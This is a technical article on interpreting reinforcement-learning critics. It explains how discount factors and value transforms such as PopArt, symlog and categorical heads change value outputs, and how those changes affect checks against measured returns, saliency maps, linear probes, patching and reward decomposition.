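When an agent repeats each action for four frames, a discount of γ = 0.99 per decision is about 0.9975 per frame, so the effective horizon is 100 decisions, or about 399 frames. An agent that chooses an action on every frame with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of only 100 frames, about a quarter as long, although both configuration files contain the same number.

The conversion is approximate because agents usually sum the rewards within a repeat without discounting them. If rewards are non-negative, this raises the value by at most a factor of γ^(−(k−1)/k). For four repeats (k = 4), the increase is at most 0.8 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 18 per cent at γ = 0.8.

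Even a small error of this kind can erase the differences between states. If an agent in the three-state loop makes one decision every three steps, each decision takes it once around the loop and earns 3 points, wherever it starts. At γ = 0.99 per decision, A, B and C all have a value of 300. If the same discount were spread over the three steps, A would have a value of 300 and B a value of 298. Repeating the action changes the value of B by less than 1 per cent, which is enough to remove the whole gap between A and B.

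### What each scheme preserves

A head output may still be useful to an interpreter who doesn't know the constants. The table lists which properties of the raw values the output preserves within one task and checkpoint. "Ratios of differences" covers comparisons such as whether the gap between A and C is half the gap between A and B.

| Scheme | Rank order | Ratios of differences | Zero point | Units | Needed to restore raw values |
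|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopArt | Yes | Yes | No | No | μ and σ |
| Dividing rewards (PPO, SimbaV2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The divisor |
| Reward centering, continuing tasks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | R̄ and γ |
| h-transform or symlog | Yes | No | Yes | No | The inverse function |
| Arctangent head | Yes | No | No | No | The reward limits |
| Bins in reward units, returns inside the support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the readout |
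| Bins in reward units, returns outside the support | No | No | No | No | Impossible |
| Reward clipping | No | No | No | No | Impossible |

"No" means there is no guarantee. Clipped rewards, for example, often preserve the order of the states. The rows for h and symlog assume that returns are not random, because when they are, the Jensen gap can change the order of expected returns. In the loop at γ = 0.8, the gap between A and C is 0.556 times the gap between A and B in raw units, but 0.509 times in symlog units.

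Nothing can undo reward clipping or saturation, but a missing μ and σ can be estimated if the interpreter can still run the agent. PopArt maps the head's output to a return along a straight line with slope σ and intercept μ, so measured returns from a few states are enough to fit it. In the loop at γ = 0.8, the head outputs for A and B are 1.268 and −1.177, and their returns are 6.148 and 3.934. The line through these two points gives σ = 0.905 and μ = 5.00. The fit also absorbs any error in the overall level or scale of the critic's values, so testing the critic for such errors requires another source for μ and σ.

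### Checking decoded values against measured returns

Comparing decoded values with returns reveals a mistake in any of the five steps. To compute the returns, the interpreter starts the agent in a sample of states, lets it follow the policy that the critic evaluates, and sums the rewards using that agent's own discount factor.

Much recent work on such checks concerns language models. There, a state is the text written so far, an action is the next token, and the only reward usually comes at the end, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With those rewards and γ = 1, which is common, the value of a state is the probability that the answer will be correct.

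The usual score is the explained variance, which compares the critic's errors with the variation in the returns G. Two different formulas go by this name or a similar one. *Le Critique* (2026) and Qi and colleagues use

1 − Var(G − V)/Var(G).

*MERL* (2019) uses the squared error instead:

1 − Σ(G − V)²/Σ(G − Ḡ)²,

where Ḡ is the average return. *VinePPO* (2024) uses the second form too, with ground-truth values in place of single returns, and adds the mean absolute error. Under both formulas, a perfect match scores 1 and a critic that always predicts the average return scores 0.

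Only the second formula detects a constant error. Suppose a critic overestimates every value in the loop by 1 per cent of the offset, which is 0.05 points at γ = 0.8 and 1 point at γ = 0.99. The first formula gives 1 in both cases, while the second gives 0.997 at γ = 0.8 and −0.49 at γ = 0.99. Forgetting to restore PopArt's μ also shifts every value by a constant, so the first formula would miss it. The average of V − G shows such errors and needs no extra data.

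Random rewards limit the score that even a perfect critic can reach. *EasyPPO* (2026) analyses critics with the law of total variance, which here takes the form

Var(G) = Var(V) + the average over states of Var(G | s).

No critic can predict the second part from the state, so a perfect critic scores Var(V)/Var(G). If every reward in the loop has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, that score is 0.23 at γ = 0.8 and 0.013 at γ = 0.99. Dividing by the variance removes the unit of reward from the comparison, but not the effect of the discount factor.

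The remedy is to average many returns from the same state. In the noisy loop, raising a perfect critic's score to 0.9 takes 31 rollouts per state at γ = 0.8 and about 670 longer rollouts per state at γ = 0.99.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) used repeated rollouts to check the critic of a language model that solves mathematical problems. They had the model finish an answer several times from each of several selected points and took the share of correct results as the state's value. This share often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's prediction stayed nearly flat. During training, the critic became better at telling good answers from bad ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. A check that used only one average per episode would therefore have shown the critic improving.

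They found the same flattening in FrozenLake, a small maze game with slippery ice, and it got worse as the maze grew. One cause they propose is that every state in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. The average squared error over an answer of T tokens then splits into two parts,

(v̄ − R)² + (1/T)Σ(v_t − v̄)²,

where v_t is the prediction at token t and v̄ is the average prediction. The second part penalizes any variation within the answer. Averaged over many answers, however, the loss is still lowest at the true success probabilities, so this penalty alone should not flatten a critic that can tell the states apart. The other proposed cause is that neighbouring states share almost all their text, so their training steps push the network in nearly the same direction. Training on only three well-separated states per answer reduced the error by 36, 11 and 21 per cent at points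 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the way through.

The returns must come from rollouts, not from the agent's training targets. Qi and colleagues computed explained variance against bootstrapped targets and found that it rose quickly to nearly 1 while training was unstable. Those targets contain the critic's earlier predictions, so the critic can match them without predicting the observed reward.

It is hard to say what score is good enough. *EVPO* (2026) added random noise to the output of a fully trained critic and concluded that a negative explained variance reliably indicates a critic that harms the policy. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, reports final scores on held-out data of 0.79 for its larger model and 0.76 for its smaller one. These numbers do not apply to other tasks, because the best possible score depends on the noise and the discount factor.

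Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a check that needs only single transitions, even ones recorded under another policy. They group states with the same predicted value and test whether the average bootstrapped target in each group equals that prediction:

v(S) = E[R + γv(S′) | v(S)].

If the groups fail the test, a one-dimensional map from old predictions to new ones can correct a wrong scale, but it can't separate states to which the critic gives the same value. For example, a critic that outputs 100 for every state of the loop at γ = 0.99 passes the test perfectly, because the average target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. Van der Laan and Kallus use "refinement error" for the error that such a map can't fix. They bound the total error by 1/(1−γ) times the sum of the calibration and refinement errors, if the data follow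 the policy's long-run distribution of states. The constant critic has no calibration error and a refinement error of 0.82, so the bound is 82, but its actual error is 0.82. At a high discount factor, a small calibration error therefore guarantees little about the total error.

### Adjusting for the discount factor

Multiplying a value by 1−γ turns the offset r̄/(1−γ) into r̄, the average reward per step. This is a sensible way to compare how much reward two agents earn in a continuing task, but it also shrinks the differences in value between states, as dividing returns by the effective horizon does in training.

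Subtracting r̄/(1−γ) preserves the differences between values but, like the reward centering of Naik and colleagues, requires an accurate estimate of the average reward r̄. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in r̄ shifts every value by one point, half the gap between A and B. The interpreter can instead subtract the average decoded value over the states that the policy visits, which is 100 in the loop. This subtraction also hides any constant error in the critic, so the interpreter should first check the decoded values against measured returns.

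The same subtraction works for critics trained to predict differential values without discounting. In *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021) point out that the true differential values average zero over the states the policy visits, but most earlier algorithms for learning them learn the values plus an arbitrary offset.

Neither adjustment suits an episodic task with sparse reward. If an episode lasts 100 steps and ends with a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.01 per step. At γ = 0.999, the formula would subtract 10 from values that never exceed 1.

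### Why no formula converts one discount to another

Suppose a function f could convert the value of any state at γ = 0.99 into its value at γ = 0.999 under the same policy. From state X, the agent gets a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards. From state Y, it gets a single reward of 2 after 69 steps.

| | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 | 1 | 2 × 0.99⁶⁹ = 1.00 |
| γ = 0.999 | 1 | 2 × 0.999⁶⁹ = 1.87 |

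The two values at γ = 0.99 differ by 0.0003, and they would be equal if the delayed reward were exactly 0.99⁻⁶⁹, about 2.0007. Then f would have to map the same number to both 1 and 1.87, which no function can do.

The argument works for any two discount factors γ and γ′. A reward of 1 now and a reward of γ^(−k) after k steps have the same value at γ, but at γ′ their values differ by a factor of (γ′/γ)^k. If γ′ is larger than γ, this factor grows without bound as k increases. Changing the discount factor can also change which state has the higher value. If the delayed reward is 1.9, Y is worth 0.95 at γ = 0.99, which is less than X, but 1.77 at γ = 0.999, which is more than X.

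An approximate conversion is possible in a continuing task whose average reward is known. Because the differential value changes little, one can replace the old offset by the new one:

V at γ′ ≈ V at γ + r̄/(1−γ′) − r̄/(1−γ).

Converting the value of state A from γ = 0.8 to γ = 0.99 gives 6.148 + 100 − 5 = 101.148, compared with a true value of 101.007. X and Y have no rewards after the first one, so r̄ is zero and the formula would leave the value of Y at 1 instead of raising it to 1.87.

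The reliable method is to run both agents from the same states and discount their rewards with the same γ. The rollouts must be long enough that the remaining discounted rewards are negligible. In the loop, those rewards total less than 0.1 points after about 690 steps at γ = 0.99, but after only 19 at γ = 0.8. If rollouts take too much compute, the interpreter can freeze each policy and train a new critic for it, with the same network architecture and discount factor for both critics and outputs in reward units.

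Re-evaluation compares only the policies, so judging the original critics still requires comparing each one with returns under its own discount factor.

### Heads at many discount factors

Some agents learn values at several discount factors at once, which partly gets around the impossibility. Write ρ_t for the expected reward t steps from now. For a fixed policy,

V_γ = ρ_0 + γρ_1 + γ²ρ_2 + …

The value at one discount factor gives one equation for the whole sequence of expected rewards, and each further head, with its own discount factor, adds another. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* that the values at all discount factors form the z-transform of the sequence, a discrete version of the Laplace transform. This transform has an inverse, so in principle those values determine every expected reward.

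Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, use the heads without recovering the rewards. If another discount function d(t) is a weighted mixture of exponential ones,

d(t) = ∫ w(γ)γ^t dγ,

then the value under d is the same mixture of the values V_γ. For example, averaging γ^t over all γ from 0 to 1 gives the hyperbolic discount 1/(1+t). In practice, a weighted sum over a limited number of heads replaces the integral. In a small test where longer paths had larger but riskier rewards, this sum predicted the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the best single discount factor gave 0.566.

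The rule requires all heads to evaluate the same policy. In Q-learning, each head may learn the value of the actions that look best under its own discount factor, in which case the heads' values do not all come from the same reward sequence.

Recovering the rewards themselves is ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny errors in the values can cause huge errors in the result. Compare two reward sequences, each with a total of 8 points:

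| Step | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Second sequence | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The difference between the two sequences' values is γ⁴⁰(1 − γ⁵)⁴. For discount factors between 0 and 1, this is largest when γ⁵ = 2/3, where it equals 0.00048. Adding heads therefore doesn't help unless the critic is accurate to a few ten-thousandths of a point.

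The same difficulty arises wherever scientists invert a Laplace transform. *Improved evaluation of deep-level transient spectroscopy on perovskite solar cells* (2019) notes that very different functions can have almost the same transform, so choosing between them requires additional information about the expected solution. *Regularization of the inverse Laplace transform by Mollification* (2023) treats the inversion as exponentially ill-posed, meaning roughly that each further bit of detail requires exponentially more accurate data.

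Two heads are enough if the interpreter knows that there is only one future reward, which is a strong assumption. For state Y, the values 1.00 and 1.87 give a delay of ln(1.87/1.00)/ln(0.999/0.99), or about 69 steps, and a 1 per cent error in one value shifts the answer by only about one step. Masset and colleagues tested this case with heads at γ = 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A small network given the three values learned to report when a reward would come, whatever its size. For general sequences they use a regularized decoder, which favors certain kinds of solution when more than one fits the values. Its output therefore depends partly on that preference, and fine detail in it may not reflect anything the critic has learned.

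### A worked comparison

Suppose one agent in the loop has a PopArt critic with γ = 0.8 and another has a symlog critic with γ = 0.99. Both critics are perfect, neither agent scales its rewards or repeats its actions, and both follow the same policy.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopArt head output, γ = 0.8 | 1.268 | −1.177 | −0.091 |
| Symlog head output, γ = 0.99 | 4.6250 | 4.6051 | 4.6151 |
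| Raw value, γ = 0.8 | 6.148 | 3.934 | 4.918 |
| Raw value, γ = 0.99 | 101.007 | 98.997 | 99.997 |
| Raw value × (1−γ), γ = 0.8 | 1.230 | 0.787 | 0.984 |
| Raw value × (1−γ), γ = 0.99 | 1.010 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Raw value − r̄/(1−γ), γ = 0.8 | 1.148 | −1.066 | −0.082 |
| Raw value − r̄/(1−γ), γ = 0.99 | 1.007 | −1.003 | −0.003 |
| Either policy re-evaluated at γ = 0.99 | 101.007 | 98.997 | 99.997 |

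The head outputs suggest that the second critic assigns A almost four times the value the first does, and that only the first assigns B a bad value. To decode the PopArt critic's outputs, the interpreter multiplies them by σ = 0.905 and adds μ = 5. The other critic's outputs only need symexp, but they must be logged with enough decimals, because rounding them to three places can shift the decoded values by 0.05 points.

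Both sets of values are now in points, and A appears to be worth 16 times as much to the second agent. Both numbers would match measured returns, because each is correct for its own discount factor. Multiplying the values by 1−γ makes both critics average exactly 1, the average reward. But the gap between A and B is then 0.443 for the first critic and 0.020 for the second, so the first agent's situation appears to vary 22 times as much.

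Subtracting the offset brings the two critics' values close together. The remaining difference of 0.14 for state A comes from their different discount factors, not from an error. At γ = 0.8, the immediate reward of 3 from A counts for more relative to later rewards, so starting in A is a slightly bigger advantage. Only re-evaluation under a shared discount factor removes this difference, and the values are then identical because the two policies are the same.

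## What the schemes do to probes, gradients and decompositions

Decoding the critic's output recovers its value for a state. Most interpretability tools are used to find what that value depends on or where the network encodes it, and the output transform distorts their results too. Most of these distortions can be derived algebraically, but few researchers have measured them in trained agents.

### Gradients and saliency maps

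A gradient measures how much an output changes per unit of change in an input, such as the brightness of a pixel. A saliency map colours each pixel by a measure of this kind. If the critic emits g(V), where g is the transform, the chain rule gives

gradient of the head output = g′(V) × gradient of V.

The table lists the slope g′ at raw values of 5 and 100, which are the offsets of the three-state loop at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.99. The last two columns show how much the raw value changes when the head output rises by 0.1.

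| Scheme | Slope at 5 | Slope at 100 | Points per +0.1 at 5 | Points per +0.1 at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopArt, σ from the loop | 1.10 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| h-transform, ε = 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.051 | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| symlog | 0.167 | 0.0099 | 0.63 | 10.6 |

If the predicted value is equally sensitive to the screen, measured in points, the gradient of an h critic is four times smaller at a value of 100 points than at 5, and that of a symlog critic is 17 times smaller. Someone who compares raw gradients could therefore conclude that the critic is insensitive to the screen in high-value states. PopArt scales values by the same factor in every state, so its gradients need correcting only for comparisons between tasks, agents or checkpoints.

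Within a single frame, the slope multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same factor, so the ranking of pixels doesn't change. Dividing each gradient map by its own maximum removes the slope, but also removes any real difference in sensitivity between frames.

Other saliency methods perturb part of the image and record the effect. For the critic, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) uses the squared difference between the value estimates before and after the perturbation. Squaring the difference also squares the distortion from rescaling. For small perturbations, the same change in points produces a score 16 times smaller at a value of 100 than at a value of 5 under h, and about 280 times smaller under symlog.

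When perturbations are large, ranking them by the size of their effect can give a different order in symlog units than in points, even within one frame. Suppose one perturbation lowers the value from 100 to 50 and another raises it to 160. The rise is larger in points (60 versus 50), but the drop is larger in symlog units (0.68 versus 0.47).

Differences in units also make it hard to compare an actor's gradients with a critic's. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), the gradients of an actor playing Breakout were invisible without a strong multiplier (250 in one figure), while the critic's were visible without one. The actor's output is not in reward units, so the critic's brighter map doesn't show that the critic relies more on the image than the actor does.

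A third family of methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the output itself backwards over the inputs, so the shift affects the results as well as the slope. In a PopArt critic, the head outputs 0 for an average state, which leaves almost no net relevance to distribute, even if the state's value is 100 points.

According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most earlier studies made a few saliency maps for a single agent and inspected them by eye. This mostly avoids the problem of scale. The paper argues for systematically measuring how saliency develops. For a critic, such measurements need a correction whenever σ or the typical value changes during training.

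### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear regression from the activations of a hidden layer to some quantity of interest. If the probe predicts well on new data, the usual conclusion is that the layer encodes the quantity linearly. Write φ for the activations of the last hidden layer. A critic that emits a single number on the symlog scale computes

symlog V = W·φ + b,

so the logarithm of the value is linear in φ by construction, and the raw value is an exponential function of it. In a PopArt critic, the raw value is itself linear in φ. Within one task and checkpoint, a probe then gets the same R² (the share of the variance it explains) for the head output as for the raw value.

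The choice of probe target matters more when the values span a wider range. Suppose the layer encodes value only through its logarithm, and the sampled states are spread evenly on the log scale. A probe for symlog V gets an R² of 1. A probe for the raw value gets 0.92 if the values run from 0 to 10 and 0.62 if they run from 0 to 1,000. With a square-root head and states spread evenly on the square-root scale up to 1,000, the raw-value probe gets about 0.94. In the loop at γ = 0.99, all values lie between 98.997 and 101.007, where the logarithm is almost linear, so both probes would fit nearly perfectly.

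To find out which scale a layer uses, an interpreter needs states with a wide range of values and two probes on the same activations, one for V and one for symlog V. Comparing their R² directly is misleading because the R² for raw values depends mostly on a few high-value states. It is better to compare the probes' errors twice, once with both sets of predictions converted to points and once with both in symlog units. If the same probe has the lower error both times, the result doesn't depend on the units. The test is most informative in earlier layers, because in the last one a probe for the head output can only recover W.

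Even a clear winner would be limited evidence. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear representation. In its simulation, a network learned to report the hidden variables of its environment. Those variables became the main axes of its activations only when training penalized the readout weights, because large weights could otherwise recover a weak signal. The same could happen in a critic's last layer, so a perfect probe for log value wouldn't show that log value is a main axis of that layer. The paper recommends also reporting how much of the layer's variance lies along the probed directions and whether the probe still works under new conditions.

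Probe scores can also miss differences that affect behaviour. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) fitted linear probes to several versions of a world model. Across the four versions that had not collapsed, the R² of the probes for states, actions and goals differed by less than 0.03, while task success ranged from 49 to 93 per cent.

### Last-layer weights

Some researchers inspect the last layer's weights to see which hidden features raise the value. PopArt rewrites these weights whenever σ changes, so σW is the quantity to compare across checkpoints. In the earlier example, W fell from 1.222 to 0.738 as σ rose from 0.905 to 1.5, but σW was 1.11 both times. For PPO with scaled rewards, the reward divisor takes the place of σ.

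This correction is enough only if the features stay the same. A network can double an activation and halve its weight without changing any value. Multiplying each entry of σW by the standard deviation of the corresponding activation over a fixed set of states gives a contribution in points, which such rescaling does not change.

Under h and symlog, the effect of a weight W, measured in points, is W/g′(V), so it varies with the state's value V. At a value of 5, the effect is 4.9 times W under h and 6 times W under symlog. At a value of 100, it is 19.7 times W under h and 101 times W under symlog.

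### Why a categorical critic has no single value direction

A categorical head has one weight vector per bin. The last layer of TD-MPC2's critic, for example, turns 512 activations into 101 logits, according to the listing in *Dream-MPC* (2026), and none of its 101 weight vectors points towards higher value in general.

The direction that raises the value follows from the softmax. Let bin i have position b_i, weight vector w_i and probability p_i, and let v = Σ p_i b_i be the readout. Differentiating a softmax probability gives

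∇p_i = p_i(w_i − Σ_j p_j w_j).

Multiplying by b_i and summing over the bins,

∇v = Σ p_i b_i w_i − v Σ p_j w_j = Σ p_i(b_i − v)w_i.

Each weight vector counts in proportion to its bin's probability and its distance from the current value. If only two neighbouring bins k and k+1 have any probability, the formula reduces to

∇v = p_k p_{k+1}(b_{k+1} − b_k)(w_{k+1} − w_k).

For the 2025 version of DreamerV3, ∇v at state A of the loop is 0.28 times the difference between the vectors of the bins at 5.6 and 6.7 if γ = 0.8. At γ = 0.99, it is 3.74 times the difference between the vectors of the bins at 95.2 and 111.7. The loss does not force these two differences to be parallel. An interpreter who wants a single direction can compute ∇v for many states and check how well the results agree before averaging them.

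Far bins can dominate the sum even when they have very little probability. DreamerV3's top bin is at 485 million points, so a probability of one in a million gives its weight vector a coefficient of 485. That is 130 times the 3.74 from the two bins that hold almost all the probability, and a probability of eight in a billion is enough to match them. The zero initialization protects the gradient as it protects the readout, because the contributions of the top and bottom bins almost cancel until a target comes near either bin.

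MuZero averages on the compressed scale, so the gradient of the raw value is the same sum, with the compressed average in place of v, divided by h′(V). The top bin is only 300 on that scale. When the raw value is 100, that bin would need a probability of about one in 2,300 to contribute as much to the gradient as each local bin.

Saturation makes the gradient vanish. When a C51 critic puts all its probability on the top atom, b_i − v = 0 for that atom, and the other atoms contribute nothing because their probability is zero. In the saturated loop, the saliency map for state A would therefore be blank, even though the state's true value depends strongly on what the agent does next.

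### Patching and ablation

Activation patching replaces some activations in one run with those from another input, to test whether those activations carry the information that distinguishes the two inputs. Ablation removes activations, for instance by setting them to zero. In both cases the interpreter measures the change in the output, and for a critic should do so after the readout. As the earlier table shows, a change of 0.1 in a symlog head's output can correspond to a change of 0.6 or 10.6 points.

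Researchers often express a patch's effect as the fraction it restores of the difference in value between the original and altered inputs. Suppose the original input's value is 100, the altered input's is 0, and the patch raises the altered input's value to 50. The patch restores 50 per cent of the difference in points, 68 per cent in h units and 85 per cent in symlog units. With an affine scheme, the result is 50 per cent in both points and normalized units, because the shift and the scale cancel.

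Whether two components appear to interact also depends on the scale. If two patches each add 1 to a symlog output that starts at 0, and together add 2, they don't interact on the head's scale. In points, each adds 1.72 alone, but together they add 6.39, almost twice the sum of their separate effects. Both descriptions are correct, so an interpreter has to specify which scale a claim about interaction uses.

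With DreamerV3's 2025 readout, a patch can change the value greatly just by moving a tiny amount of probability to a far bin. Researchers therefore also need to report the change in the bin probabilities, which exposes such cases.

A related intervention moves activations along a direction found by a probe. Zhang (2026) did this in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* with two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on Breakout and Pong. Shifting the hidden states along directions for object positions or scores produced corresponding changes in the models' predictions. The experiment did not test directions for value. In a critic with a symlog head, a fixed shift along a log-value direction would multiply large values by a nearly constant factor instead of adding a fixed number of points.

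### Splitting a value by reward source

If rewards come from several sources, an interpreter may want to know how much each one contributes to a value. This is simple in raw units because expected returns add, provided all parts use the same policy and discount factor. For example, a state worth 100 points from one source and 20 from another is worth 120 in total.

| Scheme | Output for 100 | Output for 20 | Sum of outputs | Sum decoded | True total |
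|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopArt, μ = 50, σ = 10 | 5 | −3 | 2 | 70 | 120 |
| h-transform | 9.150 | 3.603 | 12.752 | 183 | 120 |
| symlog | 4.615 | 3.045 | 7.660 | 2,120 | 120 |

The PopArt error of 50 comes from subtracting μ one extra time, so it is the same for every state. If the two parts have different shifts and scales, each must be denormalized with its own shift and scale before they are added. With h and symlog, the error depends on the values themselves, and the only remedy is to invert each part before adding them.

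*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues) proves that training one critic on the game reward and another on the intrinsic reward is equivalent to training a single critic on the combined reward, with or without h. Inverting h turns each critic's update into an ordinary Bellman backup, and the two backups add up to the single critic's backup as long as both critics evaluate the policy that is greedy for the combined value.

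The proof takes the expectation before applying h. An agent that compresses sampled targets instead gets a Jensen gap in each part, and the gaps need not match. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two sources gives a reward of 100. The total is certain, so its critic's output decodes to 100. A critic for either source learns from returns of 0 and 100, and its output decodes to 29.7 under h or 9.05 under symlog. The parts then sum to 59.5 or 18.1 instead of 100, even when every output is inverted correctly.

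Fatemi and Tavakoli also give each reward channel a weight. In one of their examples, rewards up to 1, from 1 to 10 and from 10 to 100 go to separate channels with weights of 1, 10 and 100. A decoded channel value of 0.5 can therefore mean 0.5, 5 or 50 points, depending on the channel, and a small error in the third channel, once multiplied by its weight, can exceed the whole value of the first.

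They also warn that a channel's value can't be interpreted on its own, for example as the expected return from that channel's rewards. This seems too strong for a fully trained agent. All channels bootstrap from the action with the highest total value. Once the resulting policy stops changing, each channel evaluates it, and without a Jensen gap the decoded value is the expected return from the channel's rewards under this shared policy, rather than the return the agent could get by pursuing that channel alone.

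Successor features rely on the same additivity. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the agent learns ψ_i, the expected discounted total of each feature. The value is Σ w_i ψ_i, so new reward weights w_i give new values for the same policy without retraining. With totals of 100 and 20 and weights of 1 and −1, the value is 80. Applying the same weights to the symlog outputs gives 1.570, which decodes to 3.8. Under PopArt, leaving out the shifts causes an error of Σ w_i μ_i. This error changes with the reward weights, so it is no longer a harmless constant.

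### Action gaps and temporal-difference errors

Researchers often use the action gap to judge how much a decision matters. A gap of 2 points between actions worth 6 and 4 is 0.41 in h units and 0.34 in symlog units. Between actions worth 101 and 99, the same gap is 0.10 in h units and 0.02 in symlog units, so decisions in high-value states look less important on the head's scale.

The temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), measures how far an observed step departs from the critic's prediction. For a perfect critic of the loop, it is zero at every state. Putting symlog outputs at γ = 0.99 into the formula gives 2.93 for A and −0.04 for B and C, and the value at A wrongly suggests that the critic failed to predict the reward. PopArt outputs give 0.56 for A and 1.22 for B and C.

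Agent57 decodes both values before it computes the temporal-difference errors inside its targets, so those errors are in points. Its loss then compares the compressed target with the head output. Two quantities logged from the same training step can therefore both be called "error" but have different units. A categorical critic's cross-entropy loss is not an error in value, so anyone interpreting the critic has to compute the temporal-difference error from the readouts.

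### The units in published studies

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) avoid most of these problems in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained a PPO agent at γ = 0.99 in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, then edited single features of a state and recorded how the critic's value changed. Their list of training settings includes no normalization of rewards or values, so the critic's outputs are presumably in reward units.

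Most of their tests check the order of values. For example, a state with both a diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it should have a higher value than the same state without one or both. The critic satisfied this in 95.6 per cent of 3,483 states. It valued a ripe plant above an unripe one in 99.3 per cent of cases. Any strictly increasing transform would leave these results unchanged, so the same tests would work on the outputs of an R2D2 or PopArt critic.

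Another test, by Naderi and colleagues, compared how much visible water raised the value at different levels of health and water reserves. In 82 per cent of states, the increase was largest when both were low. This result depends on the units. If water added 0.5 points to a state worth 1 and to a state worth 5, the increases in symlog units would be 0.22 and 0.08. Low health presumably lowers the value, so a symlog critic's head outputs could pass the test even if water were equally valuable at every level of health.

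They also interpret the sign of the value. The agent ended 69 per cent of its episodes by walking into lava, which carries no penalty, and 72 per cent of the states just before it did so had negative predicted values. Symlog and h preserve the sign, but under PopArt a negative head output means only that the value is below μ. All these results come from one main training run, so they may not hold for other PPO critics.

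The units are less clear in some MuZero work. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) compared the value MuZero predicts after imagining several moves with the value it predicts from the actual position. The squared error generally grew with the number of imagined moves in two board games and three Atari games. For Atari, the paper doesn't specify whether the values were decoded before the errors were computed. At a value of 100, a head error of 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.01 in head units but about 3.9 in points, so the size of the reported errors is hard to interpret. The trend within a game is less sensitive to the units, but it could still change if typical values rise or fall during an episode.

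de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, plotted the latent states of a small MuZero agent and coloured them by learned value. States with similar values formed groups. The paper doesn't give the units of the colour scale. A monotone transform would preserve the order of the colours but change how similar two states look.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) bypassed the value head by adding up the discounted rewards that the model predicted for a sequence of up to ten actions and comparing the sum with the true one. Their errors are therefore in reward units, and were larger for longer sequences and for actions the agent rarely took. These results apply to the learned model, not the critic.

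Several studies of agents with categorical critics also ran analyses that don't involve a transformed value. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained probes on TD-MPC's latent states to predict the room and the agent's direction and position. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) made saliency maps for the policy of a Dreamer-type agent.

None of these studies compares a result before and after the readout. A researcher could do this without new training by taking a trained DreamerV3 or TD-MPC2 critic, computing saliency maps and patching effects for the same states in both units, and counting how many conclusions change.
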